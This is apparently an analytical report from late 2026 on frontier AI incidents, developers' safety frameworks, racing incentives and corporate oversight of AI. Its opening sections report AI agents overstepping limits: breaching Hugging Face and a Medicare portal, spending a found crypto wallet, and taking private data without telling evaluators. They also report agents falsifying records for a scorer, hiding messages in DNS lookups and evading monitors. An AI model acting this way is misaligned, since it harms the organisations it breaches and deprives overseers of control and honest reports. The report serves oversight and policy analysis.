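METR's investigation had important limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. The investigators could not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company had responded. They also had too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of it. METR admits that it could not rule out deception by these analysis agents. This doubt applies more to METR's descriptions of why particular agents acted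 as they did than to its figures for the size of the message board and the number of participants.

### Other incidents and late disclosures

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began searching about 50 petabytes of records for similar behaviour. By the end of September, it had notified more than 100 organisations and still considered that attack the most severe case, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). OpenAI conceded that some models did not have "the ideal restrictions applied".

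In June, OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for data on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later announced (Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı*). OpenAI reported this to his government on 10 September, more than seven weeks after it had publicly disclosed the Hugging Face case.

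OpenAI did not publish four other cases from June until October, and it had discovered three of them in August or September. In one, a model found someone's cryptocurrency wallet and used it to buy something. The model considered whether it had permission and reasoned that the money was probably abandoned, or that someone else might steal it anyway. In another case, a model that was supposed to look for public information got into an organisation's internal system and downloaded 147,451 rows of private data. It did not mention this to its evaluators.

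The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, discovered on its own that OpenAI's agents had made unauthorised edits to articles. The edits were tests that readers never saw. The agents also sent millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to an outage in May, according to Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026).

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had each been involved in breaching real organisations during hacking tests dating back to April, and harmful code published by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. In August, Meta confirmed a press report that one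 of its models had broken into another company during a test and changed that company's internal systems. Meta said that Irregular, the company running the test, had accidentally given the model internet access.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When the developer told others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Public on 30 July |
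| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | June | By 10 September | Australian government on 10 September |
| OpenAI: cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | Public in October |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, public on 21 July |
| OpenAI: outside chatbot | 20 September | 20 September | Public by 25 September |

These delays matter because an organisation that does not know about an intrusion cannot fix the flaw, change its passwords or warn the people affected. In one case, agents uploaded 53 images from ChatGPT users to outside websites, where anyone with the link could open them. OpenAI could not have notified these users even without a delay, because it had separated the images from the users' accounts to protect their privacy.

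Automatic grading helps explain why OpenAI noticed the June cases so late. In one case, a model got past a block on a government website and downloaded hospital data covering 24 years. Another AI model then graded its answers, accepting some and rejecting others. The grader did not consistently report how the first model had obtained the data, so an agent that got the right answer by breaking in could look like one that had done its job well.

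On 16 September OpenAI promised to disclose such behaviour even if it did not yet know how serious an incident was. Four days later it handled the new incident much faster, though finding a recent event through live monitoring is easier than finding an old one in 50 petabytes of records.

### The pauses and the new containment rules

On 25 July OpenAI stopped training and using the research model behind the attack and the models derived from it. On 18 August it said it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

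The second pause followed the incident of 20 September, in which a model in training exploited a configuration error to send messages to an outside chatbot, hiding them in the lookups that computers use to find internet addresses. OpenAI stopped that training run and paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause ended after 11 days, when OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI announced this on 23 October.

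Anthropic said in its 31 August post that it had also halted hacking tests run by outside companies and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's new rules address the decision that its on-call staff got wrong in June. A monitoring model now reads what other models write and do during training and tests. A severe alert reaches staff at any hour, and if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. In June, by contrast, the run continued unless somebody could show a need to stop it.

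In November OpenAI described a central system, Control Room, that can stop a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that a model must get permission from Control Room before it produces an answer. If Control Room fails, all the models it covers stop. Every task a model performs as an agent also needs an approved explanation of why it is safe. OpenAI has cut off internet access for the models it is training, so they work with offline copies of the material they need.

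Before restarting training in October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the improved sandboxes. They succeeded several times, using unknown flaws in common software and mistakes in OpenAI's settings. OpenAI fixed these problems and said it had found no easy way onto the internet that its monitors would have missed. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring in an earlier pilot review. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

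The monitors are AI models, which is another reason for caution. On 6 October, a model assigned to automatically check results tried to upload fraudulent reports about them.

### Faulty tests or controls that were too weak

Anthropic, Google and Meta blamed misconfigured tests that had left their models connected to the internet. On this view, the models did roughly what they were told to do, but against real targets, and developers mainly need to check their settings more carefully. Mistakes also contributed to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had set impossible tasks, let many agents share one login and removed the usual safeguards. It later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, and found that the model's tendency to attack the surrounding systems could fall more than 100-fold.

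A misconfigured test explains how a model got onto the internet, but not why OpenAI's agents went on to attack a company when they recognised that this was outside their task. The agents also got past restrictions that were working as OpenAI had designed them, by finding flaws in commercial software that its maker did not know about. OpenAI repaired one such flaw in early July, and within days the agents were exploiting another. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

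METR's findings support parts of both explanations. The impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat, which is a fault in the test. But once the agents found each other, they did things that METR thinks even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. OpenAI had built its controls for agents that worked separately, and the models' ability to cooperate had outgrown those controls. METR did not assess whether better conventional security would have stopped the agents, so its report does not establish how much each cause was to blame.

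OpenAI's own timeline points to a failure of management as well. Its security tool worked on 27 June, and its staff correctly identified what the agents were doing two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI let the run continue, though no advance in the models forced it to. In September a configuration error again let a model reach the outside world, but this time OpenAI acted on the warning and stopped the run.

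## Safety policies rewritten under competition

When OpenAI let its hacking test continue in June 2026, its staff apparently had no clear rule about who could stop it. Developers write safety frameworks to settle such questions before a deadline or a rival's release puts pressure on them to be less cautious. But each developer writes its own framework and can change it. Anthropic replaced the central promise of its framework in February 2026, and OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its own.

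### How a safety framework works

A framework starts from capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a disaster much more likely if a model had them. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education make and use chemical or biological weapons. Developers test their models for such abilities, typically during training, before release and again after release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* explains that these tests should bring out the most a model can do, since a weaker test could miss a dangerous ability. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer has to add stronger safeguards. The policies METR compared also set conditions for halting release or further development if the safeguards are not good enough.

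OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies this scheme to three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High. For a model that reaches Critical, it also needs them during development, because such a model could do serious damage before any customer uses it. A group of OpenAI's safety leaders reviews the safeguards and advises the company's leadership, which makes the final decision.

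GPT-6 Astra was the first model for which OpenAI completed its whole procedure at the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, and it tightened its controls on the model. After more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra had crossed the threshold. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released Astra, but at first it gave only trusted testers access to the model's strongest hacking abilities.

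Tests are the weakest part of this arrangement. Testers can prove that a model can write a working exploit by getting it to write one, but a failed attempt may only mean that they prompted it badly. OpenAI dealt with this by acting before it was sure what its models could do. Judging when the safeguards are good enough is also hard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, called the High threshold for hacking vague and said it was very unclear how much assurance OpenAI would require from its safeguards against misuse.

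### Anthropic's old and new promises

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. In May 2025, Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The promise did not depend on what other developers did. Anthropic grouped the required measures into AI Safety Levels, and in May 2025 it activated the third level, ASL-3, which included classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It left the fourth level and above largely undefined.

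Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The difference between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it promises to do itself is clearest for a model that could help a moderately resourced team with expert support develop a weapon far deadlier than COVID-19. Anthropic thinks every developer of such a model should be able to argue convincingly that the model won't make an attack with such a weapon significantly more likely. This would probably require security at about RAND's fourth level, at least one level above where independent reviewers put Anthropic. Anthropic itself promises only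 to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of misuse and to advise governments on detecting such threats early.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as those that could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also wait if there is strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong safety case, and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions.

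These promises do not commit Anthropic to waiting in one obvious case, when several companies are close together and one has weak safeguards. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. If a competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could feasibly adopt, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

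In exchange, outsiders get more information. Anthropic now publishes a safety roadmap, whose contents it calls public goals rather than hard commitments, and a risk report every three to six months. The report must describe the danger that remains after precautions and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify it. If Anthropic concludes that an unreleased model it uses internally poses significant risks beyond those of its public models, it must publish a discussion of that model within 30 days.

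Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a model may go ahead. If their case rests largely on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, they need approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. This is a sensible precaution, because a company in a race can nearly always make that argument.

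Anthropic must get outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the company has removed so much from the public version that an expert could not judge the report's conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their disagreements, but Anthropic chooses who does the review. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, kept the appendix on competitors.

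### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic's main argument is that the public faces the combined risk from all developers. If one careful company stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

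Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons when it announced the change. It had expected thresholds to show clearly when a danger had arrived, so that it could tell governments and other companies. In biology, its models soon passed most of the tests that were quick and easy to run, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing these tests did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results remained ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished.

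The federal government had also shifted its focus towards competitiveness and growth, which left little hope of a federal rule binding every company. Some of the safeguards planned for later models might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited RAND's judgment that the highest of RAND's security levels was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

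Anthropic also credits the old policy with some successes. Its engineers built better classifiers because they had to meet ASL-3, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. These successes are an argument against the change, since they came from requirements Anthropic treated as binding.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, takes a middle position. GovAI would rather a company be honest about its limits than make a promise it would not keep. It welcomes the roadmap and risk reports but notes that they still rely mostly on Anthropic's own account of itself. It worries more that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without offering anything in return.

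Safety commitments could weaken even if every company acts in good faith. Suppose one developer relaxes a safeguard because a rival lacks it. A third developer can then cite both to justify doing the same, and each can truthfully say that its own decision added little to the total risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warned of this in December 2025, two months before Anthropic's change, because several companies already measured their risks against those of competitors.

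The promise to wait while ahead also applies when waiting is easiest, since a company with a long lead can accept a few months' delay. The old pledge would have mattered most in a close race. Anthropic says it might not have been able to keep the pledge then, and outsiders had expected as much. In May 2025 Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy predicted that companies would probably break their safety policies "at least in spirit" if dangerous abilities arrived within a few years (Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*). Anthropic changed its policy openly, which is better than breaking it quietly. But in its main argument, Anthropic overlooks its own part in the race, since a company that keeps up with its rivals also gives them a reason to hurry.

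### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI had planned for the same problem ten months earlier. Its April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

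OpenAI's conditions are stricter than Anthropic's in one respect: a competitor must already have released something dangerous, whereas Anthropic's duty to wait can end when a careless competitor is only close to building a dangerous model. But OpenAI judges whether it has met its own conditions, and the condition on overall risk is easy to meet once a dangerous model is on the market. Removing a filter from OpenAI's model may seem to change little if anyone can already use a competitor's unprotected one.

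In the same revision, OpenAI also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, according to the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). This change had less to do with competitors. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, accepted that society had to deal with much of this problem but argued that a developer should track a risk long before it becomes serious.

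### When waiting pays

A simple example shows why both companies made their promises depend on what their competitors did. Suppose two developers, A and B, have each finished a model and need three more months to complete its safeguards. Each can wait or release now. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for each developer, counting both sales and the risk of a disaster.

| | B waits | B releases |
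|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A releases | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If both developers wait, they share the market and nobody faces an unsafe model. If only one releases, it wins customers but risks causing a disaster, so its payoff is 3. The one that waits gets nothing, because it loses customers and still faces the danger. If both release, they share the customers and the danger is greater.

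A does better by waiting if it expects B to wait (4 rather than 3), and by releasing if it expects B to release (2 rather than 0). B faces the same choice. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It has two stable outcomes, and the developers can get stuck in the one that is worse for both.

How confident must A be? Let p be the probability that B waits. Waiting then gives A an average of 4p, and releasing gives it 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Waiting is better if

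4p > 2 + p, so p > 2/3

A developer will therefore release even if it thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival will wait. With more rivals, the developer needs to be more confident in each one. If waiting is the better choice only when every rival waits, and each rival decides independently, the developer must be about 82% sure of each of two rivals, or about 92% sure of each of five.

The result depends on the payoffs. If releasing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the first product wins customers who never switch, each developer would release even if it were certain that its rival would wait, so assurances would be useless. A fine or lawsuit that took 1 from anyone who released without safeguards would reduce the confidence a developer needs that its rival will wait from two thirds to one third. A penalty of more than 2 would make waiting the best choice in every case.

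The model also assumes that the developers are equal, choose once and at the same time, and agree about the danger. In reality they release AI systems every few months and can punish or reward each other's behaviour. They can also see some of what their rivals do, which should make waiting easier. But safeguards are much harder to observe than releases, and a developer that thinks a disaster is unlikely will value releasing first more.

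Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors fits the model well, because it amounts to a promise to wait if the others wait. Its risk reports could also help by making its precautions visible. OpenAI's clause also ties its safeguards to what others do. Two companies with such policies could keep each other careful for years, but a single release by a third could then allow both to relax their safeguards.

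By the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had large commercial reasons not to wait. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that both were preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly in record amounts. On the day OpenAI announced the limits on Astra, Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos that addressed complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals. Because of the complaints about refusals, a company could gain sales by loosening its safeguards. Anthropic's share prospectus listed "existential risks to humanity" among the dangers to its business, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*. Companies list such dangers partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the statement is weak evidence of how Anthropic will behave.

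### Late system cards and vague commitments

Developers were already falling behind on their promises in 2025, when models were less capable. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information on the model's safety tests, and OpenAI never published a system card for GPT-4.1. Both companies had promised the Biden White House to publish reports on all significant new public models.

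It is less clear whether they broke that promise. According to Transformer, some people argued that the commitment did not require a report on the day of release. OpenAI said it omitted the GPT-4.1 card because the model was not at the frontier. Even so, for several weeks people outside Google could not tell whether it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for dangerous abilities. A report published after millions of people have begun using a model cannot inform the decision to release it.

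Disclosure seems to have worsened since then. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much AI developers reveal about their models, fell from 58 to 40, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index as cited in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Competition is a plausible cause, because details that help outsiders judge a model can also help a rival build one.

SaferAI's December 2025 evaluation is the most detailed study of the frameworks themselves. SaferAI compared the published frameworks of twelve companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each company on 65 weighted criteria, covering how the company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. It gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

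Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere, a Canadian developer, last with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers acknowledged that a young industry would do badly against industries with decades of practice. They also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best commitment any company had already made on each criterion.

The gap between the best existing commitments and the median company was largest in responsibility and oversight, where the best commitments would earn 75% and the median company earned 20%. Most companies did not describe a senior executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve got no points for internal audit. Companies could fix these omissions without a scientific breakthrough. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used phrases such as "as appropriate" even for major decisions such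 as pausing development, which makes it hard to show that a company has broken a commitment.

SaferAI scored companies' written policies rather than their conduct, so a careful company with a short document could score lower than a careless one with a long document. It also scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and some scores depended on judgment. The evaluation predates Anthropic's version 3.0, so its 34% score can't be used to judge whether that version is better or worse.

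Vague policies also have a legal advantage. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. The fine is small for companies of this size, but it gives their lawyers a reason to remove any promise the company might not keep.

### OpenAI's new rules and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its new risk report. OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra at the time, and on 18 August it announced that it had paused some of its training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public.

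OpenAI paused training without waiting for an assurance from Anthropic, whereas a company in the simple model would have waited. Its own framework required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and the Hugging Face breach had just shown how much damage a failure could do. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some of its riskier training, but in response to incidents with its own models.

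OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. It dealt mainly with what a model can do and what OpenAI must have in place before releasing it, but the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was a prototype OpenAI never meant to release.

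OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an expansion of the company's monitoring. OpenAI previously focused on internal use of frontier models and the largest reinforcement learning runs, and did not monitor every training run or test in which a model used tools. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it monitors every use of tools.

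This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored work needs, so a competitor with the same hardware and no monitoring could run about a fifth more work. In the simple model, this makes releasing without safeguards more tempting. Unlike a delay of a few months, the extra computing is needed for as long as the monitoring continues.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, went further, saying that a developer should have to explain in writing why a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. Ideally this document would be a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted. It was still working on a framework to make the practice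 official. OpenAI does not appear to have issued a new Preparedness Framework by 18 November, although its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that day, said that safety cases were already slowing its releases.

According to a Wall Street Journal report on 28 September, OpenAI did shelve one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was permitted to do, as Reuters summarised in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI confirmed in its November post that it had held the model back to meet its safety standards.

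OpenAI's decision to stop GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that a company in a close race can give up a planned product. OpenAI stopped the model because of how it tended to behave, although the thresholds in the Preparedness Framework measure what a model is able to do. Under a framework based only on ability, OpenAI might have released it, since it had already released GPT-6 Astra with safeguards for that model's Critical hacking skills.

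The decision hurt OpenAI less than it could have. The company had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so it still had a new flagship to sell. It had also just paused training after another model in training reached the internet, and releasing a disobedient model days later would have been hard to defend. OpenAI also continued the series, and by 20 November it was publishing test results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

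### Disputes inside the companies

Some employees thought even these measures were not enough. On 24 November, Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing over whether to release their most capable models at all. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal discussions. Some of these people believed the companies could fix the problems. Others wanted to keep future models for internal use or stop training new ones, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

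Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly had two technical worries. One was that reinforcement learning would teach smarter models to cheat, as it had apparently done before the Hugging Face breach. The other was that the companies might not catch the cheating, because they rely on reading a model's written reasoning, and the most advanced internal models reportedly hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations that would satisfy a human monitor. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* quotes one researcher who told Axios that if developers build models smarter than people, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

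Several employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety and no longer understood how serious the risks were. In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) had already cited a source who described real concern among researchers after the Hugging Face breach.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that a model could be dangerous even if it never left the company, and that Anthropic might delay or withhold releases "even when it costs us". Business Today also reported that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen its security. As reported, neither spokesperson addressed the charge that executives were out of touch.

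All of this comes from people Axios did not name. The many articles that followed repeated its account without independently confirming it. Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story but a small part of two large companies, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. Readers cannot tell how many employees want training to stop, or whether those employees work on safety, products or something else.

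The technical worries are easier to believe because METR had already found OpenAI's agents falsifying records to deceive an automatic scorer. But METR's evidence does not establish the further claim that newer models deceive the people who monitor them.

Anthropic's reply identifies a real weakness in the proposal to keep the best models inside the companies, one that the attack on Hugging Face had shown. But Anthropic also had a powerful internal model. Its August risk report described an unreleased "Model 2", which was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks and which staff used heavily for programming, agent work and producing data (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). Anthropic had no plans to release it and told Axios that it routinely trains experimental models it does not intend to sell.

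Keeping a model internal protects the public from customers who would misuse it, but it also gives the developer a better tool for building the next model and leaves fewer outsiders able to examine what it does. Neither company promised to halt training, the only step that would address the concerns of the employees who fear that models are already becoming too capable to control.

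## Companies that adopt AI faster than they can supervise it

Companies that use AI have to decide for themselves whether a shop's customer service agent may pay refunds, or who checks the code an agent writes for a bank. Developers' safety frameworks do not settle these questions, and many companies began using agents on a large scale before they had answered them.

### What governing AI means inside a company

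A retailer whose AI agent answers complaints and pays refunds, for example, first needs a list of every AI system it uses, with each system's purpose and the data it handles. The list should include AI features in other companies' software, because a supplier's product can let intruders in, as Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic showed.

Permissions determine what an AI agent can do. A retailer might let its agent read orders and pay refunds of up to £50, but not change prices or delete records. The company's software should enforce these limits, since an agent can misread or ignore a written instruction. Permissions also have to cover contractors. A private forum group used contractor access to reach Claude Mythos Preview.

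Human review means that a person approves an action beforehand or checks it afterwards. Approving every refund would make the agent nearly pointless, so the retailer might require approval only for refunds above £50 and check a sample of the rest. The retailer also needs logs of what the agent did and which data it used to work out which customers received the wrong refund.

Finally, a named person must be accountable for the agent's failures and have the authority to switch it off. A commentary from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, argues that a company also needs fallback options and procedures it has tested. For example, the retailer needs someone to answer complaints if it switches off its agent on a Saturday night.

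### Tools the employer has not approved

An inventory is incomplete if employees use AI without telling their employer, which is called "shadow AI". An employee might paste a customer's complaint into a chatbot through a personal account. The employer then has no contract with the provider and no record of what the employee shared, and the employee can keep the conversation after leaving the job. The provider may also pass the text to another company, as Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of doing.

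An MIT study reported by Fortune (2025) found that only 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions to language models, while over 90% had at least some employees who regularly used personal AI tools for work. The researchers interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders, so both percentages are rough.

Lenovo, which sells computers and IT services to businesses, surveyed 6,000 employees at organisations with at least 1,000 workers. Between a fifth and a third used AI outside the IT department's control, according to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*. In *Shadow AI in government*, Butler (2026) reports that 27% of government professionals said they used tools their organisation had not approved.

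Employees often have practical reasons for using unapproved AI tools. In a survey reported in the Journal of Accountancy, 52% said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33% said those tools fully met their needs. Three quarters of those using unapproved tools admitted sharing possibly sensitive information with them, and 57% said their direct managers knew they used the tools, which in effect means approval without any checks if the managers do nothing.

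Banning personal AI tools would not necessarily solve the problem. The MIT researchers found that these tools often brought a better return than companies' official projects, so a company that banned them could lose useful work. Employees who ignored the ban would also have more reason to hide what they were doing. Giving staff a good approved tool removes much of the temptation to use unapproved ones.

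### A company that doubled its output of code

Supervision can also fall behind when management chooses the tools and encourages everyone to use them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of an unnamed, mid-sized software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineering productivity within twelve months. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main version of the program.

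The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 code changes from January 2024 to April 2026. Their main analysis covered the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, of whom 451 adopted AI tools and 113 never did. The average number of changes an active developer proposed each month rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 by April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase.

AI may have caused only part of the increase. To estimate its effect, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they adopted AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. If a developer's output rises by 30% after adoption while those colleagues' output rises by 10%, the estimated effect is an increase of about 18% (1.30 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 1.18).

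By this method, AI raised output to about 1.46 times its earlier level at the usage the company had reached by April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain because the developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers do not appear to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

### What happened to review

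The company's total output grew even faster than output per developer, to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of people reviewing code grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

| Measure | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
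| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Changes that developers merged | 91% | 85% |

In early 2025, about 11 of every 100 changes at the company received no human review. By April 2026, the company was producing 310 changes for every 100 it had produced in early 2025, and about 99 of those 310 received no human review. The number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65 over the same period, so people were doing more detailed reviewing than before, but not enough to keep up with the increase in changes.

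A simple calculation shows the pressure on reviewers. If the total hours for review stay fixed,

time per change = review hours ÷ number of changes

If total review time stays the same while the number of changes grows to 2.09 times what it was, the time for each change falls to 48% of what it was. A team that spends 40 hours a month reviewing 80 changes has 30 minutes for each. With 167 changes, it has just over 14 minutes. If each change also grows from 35 lines to 61, the time per line falls from about 51 seconds to 14.

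The company let many changes skip human review, rather than cutting review time equally for every change. It relied instead on AI review and, towards the end of the study, automatic approval. He and colleagues did not measure review hours, but the slowest tenth of changes that received a detailed human review still took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with 63 hours before output rose sharply.

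The researchers found that changes the company had labelled as AI-written were about as likely to receive a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month. By then AI wrote about 90% of all changes, so the decline in human review affected the company's code as a whole.

### Why steady revert rates do not settle the question of quality

Reverts, which take a merged change back out of the program, fell slightly as a share of all changes. They should have become more common if reviewers had suddenly started letting through much worse code. The merge rate fell by six points, though He and colleagues describe it as essentially flat.

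A steady merge rate is weak evidence of code quality, because the rate depends partly on how strict reviewers are. If reviewers become more lenient as the code gets worse, the rate may stay the same.

Reverts are better evidence because they happen after the merge, but somebody has to notice a fault first. A security flaw may go unnoticed for years, and code that is hard to maintain may never cause a revert. Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. The researchers estimated that, for April 2026 usage, bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. They could not tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

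Reverts can also fall as a share of changes while rising in number. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level. If a developer used to make 100 changes, 2 of them reverts, that developer would now make 180, of which 2.8 would be reverts. That is a lower share, but the developer would be undoing more work.

Still, the figures make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely. After the researchers adjusted for how busy developers were, they also found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. AI reviewers may have caught faults that people would have missed, and a person who approved a change without comment may have read it carefully. The company could learn more by having engineers closely examine a random sample of merged changes.

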